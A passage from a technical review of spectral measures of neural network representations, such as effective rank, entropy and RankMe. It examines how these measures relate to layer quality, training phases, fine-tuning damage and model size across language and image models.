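A measure that describes a whole network well may not show which of its layers matter. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarise how similar a model's hidden states are from layer to layer in a single number. When they used changes in that number to rank layers for removal, it did poorly compared with a much simpler score, which measures how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden states. They recommend the simple score, or ablation, for decisions about individual layers. Their number describes similarity between layers rather than the spectrum within one, but Diff-eRank had a similar limitation, as it worked for whole OPT models but did not order their layers consistently.

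### Embedding scores and the compressed middle

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues instead ask which layer supplies the best vectors for use outside the model. They tested every layer on 32 embedding tasks, in which a program turns each text into one vector and uses the vectors to classify, group or compare texts. An intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly all the tasks, and choosing the best layer raised the average score by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model.

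They then compared the scores with seven measures at each layer of Pythia-410M. Two are spectral entropies, one computed over the tokens within a prompt and the other over the averages of different prompts. Curvature is the average angle by which the path turns from token to token. Three others, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, test whether two versions of a prompt with different typing errors stay close together. All the measures were strongly related to the scores, and all except InfoNCE were inversely related. Lower entropy went with better embeddings, as the concentration account predicts.

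The relations were strongest, however, for DiME, curvature and InfoNCE, which all use information that the spectrum of a single activation matrix lacks. Curvature, for example, depends on the order of the tokens, so shuffling the rows of the matrix would change the curvature but not the singular values. In BERT, which reads text in both directions at once, the relations were strongest for LiDAR and the entropy across prompts, so the best measure depends on the model.

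Depth is a problem here too. Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, and the residual stream makes neighbouring layers nearly copies of each other. The embedding score rises towards the middle of the network and then falls, while entropy does the opposite. Two smooth curves of this shape will correlate strongly whatever their causes. Each layer's distance from the middle of the network, which involves no activations, would also correlate strongly and negatively with the scores. Skean and colleagues mainly report distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and detects curved relations as well as straight ones, but it is no better than Spearman correlation at separating two effects of depth.

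An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reports a more modest figure for a larger model, a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of Llama3-8B's intermediate layers and its performance on MMLU.

Comparisons between models give mixed support. Skean and colleagues examined five image transformers. In the four that do not generate images piece by piece, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. The fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next word, and it had both a dip in entropy and a peak in accuracy at its middle layers. This suggests that the dip and the peak are related to each other, or at least to the same kind of training. But of two versions of Llama3-8B retrained to produce better embeddings, the one trained without labels had higher entropy within prompts than the original, and the one trained with labels had lower.

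Roy and Vetterli's effective rank (RankMe) is never smaller than the exponential of the spectral entropy, which is the energy effective rank, but the paper's first theorem states the opposite. A high entropy therefore guarantees a high RankMe, but not the reverse. The error arises because the proof scales both the singular values and their squares to sum to one, yet still treats the second list as the squares of the first. This is possible only if just one singular value is nonzero. The error does not affect the measured correlations.

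Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at several points inside each layer. They found only mild compression in the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts, and a sharp drop in entropy after the residual connection adds those outputs to the running sum. LieQ measures projections, which the layer computes from normalised hidden states before that addition. The two papers therefore measure different compression, and a correlation found in one is little evidence about the other.

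### The best layer for what

The middle layers are best for embeddings, but not for predicting text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested both on the same models. They measured prediction with the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding matrix to the hidden states of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Perplexity on WikiText-2 fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at full depth, and in several models the drop was sharpest near the end. On multiple-choice questions, the larger models' accuracy stayed close to its starting level until 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the network, then rose quickly.

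The accuracy of a linear probe trained at every layer on the same questions peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the depth and then declined. Performance on the 32 embedding tasks peaked in the same region, where it was 10 to 20 per cent higher than in the early and late layers. For the same model and questions, the best layer depended on how the answer was extracted.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this to compression. They argue that embedding tasks benefit when a layer keeps a few broad distinctions and drops the rest, whereas generation needs the later layers to restore detail. The match in depth is weaker evidence than it looks, because their compressed phase covers about 20 to 85 per cent of the network, and almost any curve that peaks near the middle would peak inside that range. The low entropy also comes mostly from the first token's enormous hidden state, which a classifier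 does not use if it reads another token's. In LLaMA3 8B the first token's state is enormous in nearly every layer, so entropy can explain little of why some of those layers give better embeddings than others. A better test would be to ablate the massive activations and measure embedding scores, which should fall if compression helps.

The logit lens is also biased. It reads a middle layer with a matrix trained to fit the last one, so it can miss information that later layers would convert into a usable form. *Capacity without Access* (ICML 2026) bases its explanation on this mismatch. It distinguishes a layer's capacity (the richness and diversity of its spectrum) from its accessibility (how closely its features align with the directions that affect the output). Intermediate layers had a broad spectrum but projected only weakly onto those directions. To test whether this matters, the researchers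 added a small pathway that carries intermediate hidden states directly to the final readout, and observed how the model's behaviour changed. They conclude that the middle layers encode new features, but that these contribute little to the prediction because they are barely accessible to the output.

This description of the middle layers as spectrally rich seems to contradict the compression valley. The difference may come from how each group treats the extreme tokens, which mattered so much in Qwen3-0.6B. A layer with a rich spectrum can still have little influence on the output, and no summary of the singular values would reveal this. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) generalises the argument about rescaling coordinates, proving that such changes can give effective rank any feasible value without affecting the information that the network holds and uses. The paper adds that the normalisation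 steps in a real transformer rule out all such changes except rotations, so the spectrum is still a property of the trained model, but it has to be measured separately from what the model represents and what it uses.

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) selects layers by the opposite criterion from LieQ's, preferring those with high spectral entropy on the grounds that they are more informative. It looks for hidden states that can help with speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a process that needs less compute guess several tokens ahead for the full model to check. In Llama3.1-8B, entropy was high at the first layer, then dropped before climbing to a peak around layer 27. To avoid choosing the first layer, the method also requires layers to be past the middle of the network. Entropy did not show which layers would work well in combination, so the paper used other measures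 for that.

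## Whether the measures follow a model's performance through training

Comparisons between layers are hard to interpret because many other properties also change with depth. Researchers can avoid that problem by following a single layer of one model through training. If a concentrated spectrum indicates useful structure, the layer's effective rank should fall as the model improves and rise when training damages it. Experiments have found both patterns, but they have also found effective rank rising as a model improves and falling when training damages it.

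### Rise and fall during pretraining

Li and colleagues measured the energy effective rank of OLMo-2 and Pythia models at many points in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. They used the last layer's hidden states for the final tokens of 15,000 web passages. The prediction loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank fell, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again.

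The first fall in rank is brief and happens while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is still rising to its maximum. The models still perform poorly at this point. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2 7B produces repetitive text that ignores its context, so the low rank looks like the collapse that worries image-model researchers. The later expansion and contraction appeared in models of every size from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in the intermediate layers as well as the last. OLMo-2 7B seems to expand again late in training, so the contraction may not be the final phase.

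Li and colleagues linked each of the two longer phases to an ability. For the expansion, they compared the models with a program that has no neural network. To predict a token, the program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training corpus and counts which tokens follow it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, these runs were five tokens or shorter in 89 per cent of cases. The Spearman correlation between the program's probabilities and the model's rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. They interpret this as the memorisation of short phrases.

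Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low until about that peak and improved mostly during the contraction. Accuracy on the multiple-choice science questions of SciQ improved in both phases. The researchers suggest that TriviaQA requires the model to combine information over longer stretches of text, an ability it learns later, and that SciQ does not.

They also correlated SciQ accuracy with two spectral measures, the decay exponent α and the effective rank, over the course of each model's training. A high α or a low effective rank means the spectrum is concentrated.

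| Model | Correlation of accuracy with α | Correlation of accuracy with energy effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.810 | −0.759 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.668 | −0.713 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.694 | −0.635 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.837 | −0.885 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.836 | −0.839 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.540 | −0.616 |

All twelve coefficients have the sign that the concentration account predicts, but each combines phases in which the relation differs. SciQ accuracy and effective rank rise together during the expansion and move in opposite directions during the contraction, so the overall sign depends partly on how many measurements come from each phase. Saving more checkpoints during the expansion could weaken the coefficient for the same training run, or even make it positive.

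Li and colleagues' p-values, as low as three in a billion, also overstate the evidence. They imply about 20 measurements for each Pythia model, and their calculation assumes that these are independent, although a model changes only gradually between measurements. Wang points out more generally that a training run is one observation, however often it is measured. There are six runs here, five of them on the same data in the same order.

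### A simple model that expands and contracts

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of the phases in a much simpler network. It multiplies each input by a matrix to get a few features, and multiplies the features by a second matrix to get a score for each class. The classes stand for the possible next tokens. If the two matrices start out suitably matched, gradient descent changes each singular value σᵢ of the features according to

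rate of change of σᵢ = gᵢσᵢ

where gᵢ depends on how well the remaining prediction errors line up with direction i. Li and colleagues emphasise that growth is proportional to σᵢ, so directions that are already strong gain most.

If gᵢ were the same for every i, though, all singular values would grow by the same percentage, and the energy shares and effective rank would not change. For example, singular values of 2 and 1 give an energy effective rank of 1.65, and so do 4 and 2. Starting from 2 and 1, doubling only the smaller value raises the effective rank to 2, and doubling only the larger lowers it to 1.25. The phases therefore depend on which directions the errors favour at each stage.

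In the simulations, the network first separates the most frequent classes. The features then expand as its predictions for those classes become more confident. Finally, it learns the rare classes, reusing existing directions because it has fewer features than classes. The dominant direction gains most, and the effective rank falls. This contraction disappears if all classes are equally frequent, if the network has nearly as many features as classes, or if squared error replaces the usual loss.

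Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. If the same mechanism operates in them, the contraction comes from fitting more distinctions into too few dimensions, not from discarding noise. But the simulation leaves out almost everything else about a transformer. Its features are a linear function of the inputs, and the inputs are orthogonal, so learning about one input does not directly change the features of the others.

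### Different kinds of post-training

Li and colleagues tracked Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through three stages of post-training, the further training that helps a language model follow instructions and answer better. The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example responses. It rose again during direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the model learns from pairs of responses to favour the one people preferred. It fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the model generates its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones.

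They attribute the rise under DPO to its loss function, which has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example. Contrastive training teaches a network to tell matching items from non-matching ones, and earlier work on image models had found that this training makes representations more complex.

The fall under RLVR came with less varied answers. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, Li and colleagues drew many answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one of k answers was right. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat its predecessor at k = 16 but lost to it at k = 256. This can happen if one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model scores 50 per cent at any k, while the second scores 28 per cent at k = 16 and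 99 per cent at k = 256. Whether the more concentrated model is better therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues took versions of OLMo-2 1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each separately on two collections of conversations, Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm. A language model then judged which of the two resulting chatbots answered better. As pretraining went on, the effective rank of the starting model increased, and the share of comparisons won by the Anthropic-HH version fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that models with long pretraining and high rank are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. But longer pretraining changes a model in many ways, and the experiment does not separate the effect of rank from the effects of the other changes. They describe their findings overall as "primarily correlational".

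### Fine-tuning that damages a model

Wang tested the link between rank and quality by deliberately damaging Qwen3-0.6B through fine-tuning. Each kind of fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps with three random seeds. The healthy runs used the Dolly-15k instructions at a normal learning rate. The others used a learning rate 15 times higher with no warmup, only eight Dolly examples repeated throughout, or only one category of Dolly questions. If each training sequence held one example, the model saw each of the eight examples about 500 times.

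Wang measured the effect by running the same held-out Dolly passages through the model each time and using the last layer's hidden states, scaled to equal length. The table gives averages over the three seeds, with perplexity computed from the average loss.

| Fine-tuning | Held-out loss | Perplexity | Energy effective rank | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.530 | 12.6 | 174.8 | 812.6 |
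| Learning rate 15 times higher | 3.153 | 23.4 | 183.2 | lower than healthy |
| Eight examples repeated | 4.429 | 83.8 | 329.2 | 877.9 |
| One category of questions | 2.586 | 13.3 | 179.4 | 816.4 |

Repeating eight examples harmed performance by far the most, yet it nearly doubled the energy effective rank. It also raised RankMe in every seed. Choosing the model with the highest rank, as Garrido and colleagues do with image models, would have selected the worst one.

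This regime fits the opposite view, that a spread-out spectrum is a bad sign. Healthy fine-tuning slightly lowered the energy effective rank, from about 192 in the unmodified model. But the high learning rate also damaged the model, and centred RankMe fell in those runs by 3.6 times the combined standard deviation across seeds. The energy effective rank rose slightly in the same runs, but by no more than random variation could explain. The repeated examples therefore contradict the rule that high rank is good, but the opposite rule fails for the high learning rate when rank is measured with centred RankMe.

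Wang describes the effect of the repeated examples as dispersion rather than collapse. The leading direction's share of the variance dropped from 13.1 to 9.1 per cent. If the remaining variance had kept its old distribution, that drop would have raised the energy effective rank from 192 to only about 220, so most of the rise to 329 must come from a more even spread among the other directions. Wang does not claim to know why overfitting has this effect. The effect sets in quickly, since all the measures had levelled off by step 200.

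A separate set of runs shows how much the results depend on centring. Each run began with 300 steps of healthy fine-tuning, then continued for another 600 in one of several ways. One continuation used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 8 times the normal learning rate. The table shows the range of changes in RankMe across the three seeds during those 600 steps.

| Continuation | RankMe, not centred | RankMe, centred |
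|---|---|---|
| Healthy | +1.2 to +2.9 | −0.9 to −0.2 |
| High learning rate | −1.5 to +14.4 | −16.4 to −4.7 |
| Eight examples repeated | +95.8 to +109.4 | +64.6 to +74.0 |
| School mathematics | +13.7 to +18.0 | +3.3 to +3.8 |

Under the high learning rate, centred RankMe fell in all three seeds, while uncentred RankMe rose in two of them. A drop in the average cosine similarity between tokens' hidden states, which Wang also measured in these runs, may explain the difference. For vectors of equal length, this average is nearly equal to the share of energy in their common mean. As the mean weakens, a strong direction in the uncentred spectrum shrinks, and the spectrum becomes more even. Centring removes the mean, leaving only the deviations from it, which had become more concentrated.

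A change in rank need not mean that training has failed. In the mathematics runs, both versions of RankMe rose slightly. The loss on GSM8K problems outside the training set fell from 1.40 to about 1.10, which was the purpose of the training, but the loss on Dolly rose from 2.58 to 2.98 as the model partly forgot earlier learning. A user cannot judge from the rank alone whether the improvement on GSM8K was worth the forgetting.

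### A spectral alarm against held-out loss

Since damage can push the rank either way, an alarm that responds only to a falling rank will miss some of it. Wang built an alarm that responds to both directions and tested it on the runs that share a healthy beginning, measuring every 10 steps. The alarm uses five quantities: centred RankMe, the energy effective rank, k95, the average cosine similarity, and a score for unevenness that compares the arithmetic and geometric means of the variances. It expresses each new value as a number z of standard deviations from the healthy average and updates a running total:

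new total = max(0, old total + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 at each measurement cancels small fluctuations, while a lasting shift builds up. A value that stays 2 standard deviations too high adds 1.5 to the total each time. Each quantity also has a second total, which uses −z in place of z to detect falls. This makes ten totals, and the alarm goes off when any of them passes its threshold.

Wang set the thresholds using the healthy runs of two seeds and tested them on the third, repeating this for each seed. With three kinds of damage, that gives nine tests. For comparison, a simple alarm went off when the held-out loss was more than 3 standard deviations above its healthy average. The table counts steps from the point where the runs split.

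| Continuation | Spectral alarm | Loss alarm | Spectral lead in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight examples repeated | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| School mathematics | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| Healthy | false alarms at 60, 460 and 450 | none | – |

The spectral alarm detected the damage in all nine tests. It went off one 10-step interval before the loss alarm in one test, at the same time in two, and later in the other six. The conventional alarm, which is triggered only by a fall in centred RankMe, did not go off in 600 steps of training on repeated examples.

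The spectrum adds some information about the kind of damage. Repeated examples triggered the alarm through a rise in centred RankMe, whereas a fall gave an early signal with the high learning rate and in two of the three mathematics runs. This distinction depends on timing, because centred RankMe in the mathematics runs ended slightly above where it started.

The comparison favours the loss in one respect, because Wang used the same loss on the same passages to define damage. The loss also varied so little between healthy runs that an increase of about 0.03 was enough to set off its alarm. The spectrum might do better at predicting a later drop in some other ability. In the mathematics runs, the loss took 190 to 220 steps to rise 0.30 above its healthy level, and the spectral alarm came well before this serious damage, but the loss alarm came even earlier. Computing a language model's loss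 also needs only unlabelled text, so a developer who only wants a warning has little reason to use the spectrum.

The false alarms are a more serious weakness. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent, each of the ten totals can have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of one. Two healthy runs cannot establish such a small rate, because the measured rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Healthy runs with different seeds also differed from each other more than any single run fluctuated. After seeing the results, Wang tried measuring each run relative to its own starting point, which eliminated one of the three false alarms.

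All of these results come from one small model, and Wang has not tested whether larger models react the same way. The rank rose strongly with damage in only one regime. The experiments refute the general rule that damage lowers the rank, but they do not show how often damage raises it.

### When size drives both quantities

Researchers also compare finished models with one another, but model size can confound these comparisons just as training time can within a run. Larger models usually perform better, and they tend to have wider layers, which give their hidden states more directions to spread over. Suppose size has a correlation of 0.9 with both accuracy and effective rank, and that accuracy and effective rank have no other connection. If the relations are linear, accuracy and effective rank will still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

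A partial correlation removes the part that size explains. If r is the correlation between accuracy and effective rank, and a and b are their correlations with size, it equals

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.81 falls to 0 and one of 0.9 falls to 0.47. Diff-eRank's rise with OPT model size is open to this objection.

In *NerVE*, for example, Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 models with feedforward layers of eight widths and measured the participation ratio of the activations inside those layers, which are the values of the internal neurons, not hidden states. Across the eight widths, the correlation between participation ratio and perplexity was between −0.89 and −1.00, depending on the activation function. Jha and Reagen suggest using short trial runs to rank possible designs by such measures. But a wider layer has more parameters as well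 as more directions. In the usual design, which normalises the input to each block, the participation ratio per neuron hardly changed as the layer became wider, so the participation ratio itself grew roughly in proportion to width. The number of neurons would therefore probably have predicted perplexity about as well, without any trial runs.

The same paper provides a counterexample at a fixed model size. Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 models without the usual normalisation of activations and instead constrained the feedforward weights in different ways. Forcing the weight vectors to have length 1 raised the participation ratio above 600 and gave a perplexity of 3.122. Limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix gave a participation ratio of only about 200 but a better perplexity of 3.000. With no constraint the perplexity was 3.081, so the model with the highest participation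 ratio did worse than the unconstrained one.

They attribute this to a spectrum that remained top-heavy by their other measure, eigenvalue early enrichment. The two measures can disagree because early enrichment also depends on the unused directions. A feedforward layer in a GPT-2 of this size normally has 3,072 neurons. If 600 directions shared the variance equally and the rest had none, the participation ratio would be 600, but early enrichment would be 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. Their explanation may be right, but it relies on choosing the measure after seeing which model did better.

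In other comparisons in *NerVE* between models of equal size, the better models did have more spread-out spectra. A GPT-2 with rotary position encoding, which gives the model information about each token's position, reached a perplexity of 15.20, compared with 16.78 without position encoding, and had higher participation ratios in its middle and later layers. Among three optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, Muon gave both the best perplexity and the highest participation ratios in the middle layers. Dion raised the participation ratio mainly in the early layers and gave a worse perplexity than Muon. A higher participation ratio thus often accompanies a better model, but the relationship depends on which layers are measured.

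### Image models by architecture and training objective

Arputharaj and colleagues studied 260 image models, enough to examine some of these influences separately. The table gives the Spearman correlations between their measures and the accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-100, one of their six datasets, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. ConvNeXt, RegNet, ResNet and ViT are families of network design. Self-supervised models learn without labels.

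| Models | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Stable rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.23 | −0.60 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.82 | 0.27 | −0.20 | −0.81 |
| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | 0.47 | −0.56 |
| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.48 | −0.56 |
| Self-supervised | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.66 | −0.69 |
| Supervised | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.12 | −0.56 |

RankMe's correlation with performance looks weak when all the models are pooled but strong within each family. Across the six datasets, the within-family correlation was positive and statistically significant in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset. Much of this seems to reflect width, though, because dividing RankMe by the number of dimensions weakened the correlation in every family on CIFAR-100 and made it negative in two. RankMe need not grow in proportion to width, so this correction is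 crude, and the negative correlations do not prove that a smaller spread is better.

How these measures relate to accuracy also depends on the training objective. RankMe divided by width correlated positively with accuracy in self-supervised models and negatively in supervised ones. Stable rank also tracked accuracy much better in self-supervised models, where the correlation was positive and significant on all six datasets. Many self-supervised methods have to prevent collapse, which is not an aim of supervised training, and a measure of spread can show whether they succeeded. But the comparison included only 32 self-supervised models, against 209 supervised ones.

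The study also provides evidence against an ideal value of 1 for the decay exponent α. Among models with α below 1, those closer to 1 tended to be less accurate on CIFAR-100, with a correlation of −0.54. On Flowers-102, a dataset of flower photographs, the correlation between α and accuracy changed from about 0.3 to about −0.3 when Arputharaj and colleagues fitted the line to only the first half of the spectrum.

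Intrinsic dimension, the nearest-neighbour measure, was the most consistent. Lower values went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.76. When Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the logarithm of parameter count, the correlation weakened from −0.60 to −0.43 on CIFAR-100, strengthened slightly from −0.63 to −0.67 on ImageNet, and disappeared on Places-365, a collection of scenes. Within the ResNet family, intrinsic dimension correlated significantly with accuracy on only two of the six datasets.

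Representations with a low intrinsic dimension can still have a high effective rank, so this result does not support the view that concentrated spectra are better. For example, a curve that winds through a hundred directions in turn has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single number specifies a position along it, but its effective rank can be close to 100. The most accurate image models may have a simple, curved structure like this, which cannot be detected from the singular values.

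### Spectral measures against parameter count

Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, compared how well spectral measures and parameter count predict the accuracy a model loses on data unlike its training data. They tested 116 models of text, images, proteins and other data. Their spectral measures describe weight matrices, not hidden states, so the study bears only indirectly on activation spectra. It is still a useful guide to how well parameter count can predict by comparison.

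They divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and type of training, and selected the most suitable weight statistic for each group. The absolute correlation between that statistic and the loss of accuracy averaged 0.824. The average for the logarithm of parameter count was 0.686. In six of the 15 groups, parameter count did at least as well as the selected statistic.

The spectral measures had an advantage because Bae and colleagues could pick a different one for each group. When one weight statistic was used for all groups, the best averaged 0.724, hardly more than parameter count. The groups are small, some with only five models, so selection can produce high correlations by chance. A measure unrelated to robustness will reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, in 13 per cent of groups of five. The selected statistics are of seven kinds, and if seven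 unrelated measures were tried on a group of five, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one reached 0.8.

The direction of the relation also differed between groups. A higher average stable rank was associated with a larger loss of accuracy in BERT-like text models (a correlation of 0.81) but a smaller loss in protein models of a similar design (−0.89). When all 116 models were pooled, the average correlation dropped to 0.245.

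As a stricter test, Bae and colleagues wrote down the expected direction for three new families of models before measuring their robustness, and all three predictions were correct. However, two of the families contained only two models each, and the larger model was more robust in both, so the rule that larger models are more robust would also have predicted those results. The third family consisted of 11 models that analyse electrical recordings from the brain, and had a correlation of 0.82.

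In one experiment that did act on activations, Bae and colleagues kept only the 64 strongest directions of the features that a classifier receives from each of 22 language models. The gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data shrank by 24 per cent, but the models retained only 87.5 per cent of their accuracy on familiar data. The gap can shrink even when results on unfamiliar data get worse. For example, with those two changes, a model that scored 80 per cent on familiar data and 60 per cent on unfamiliar data would drop to 70 and about 55 per cent.
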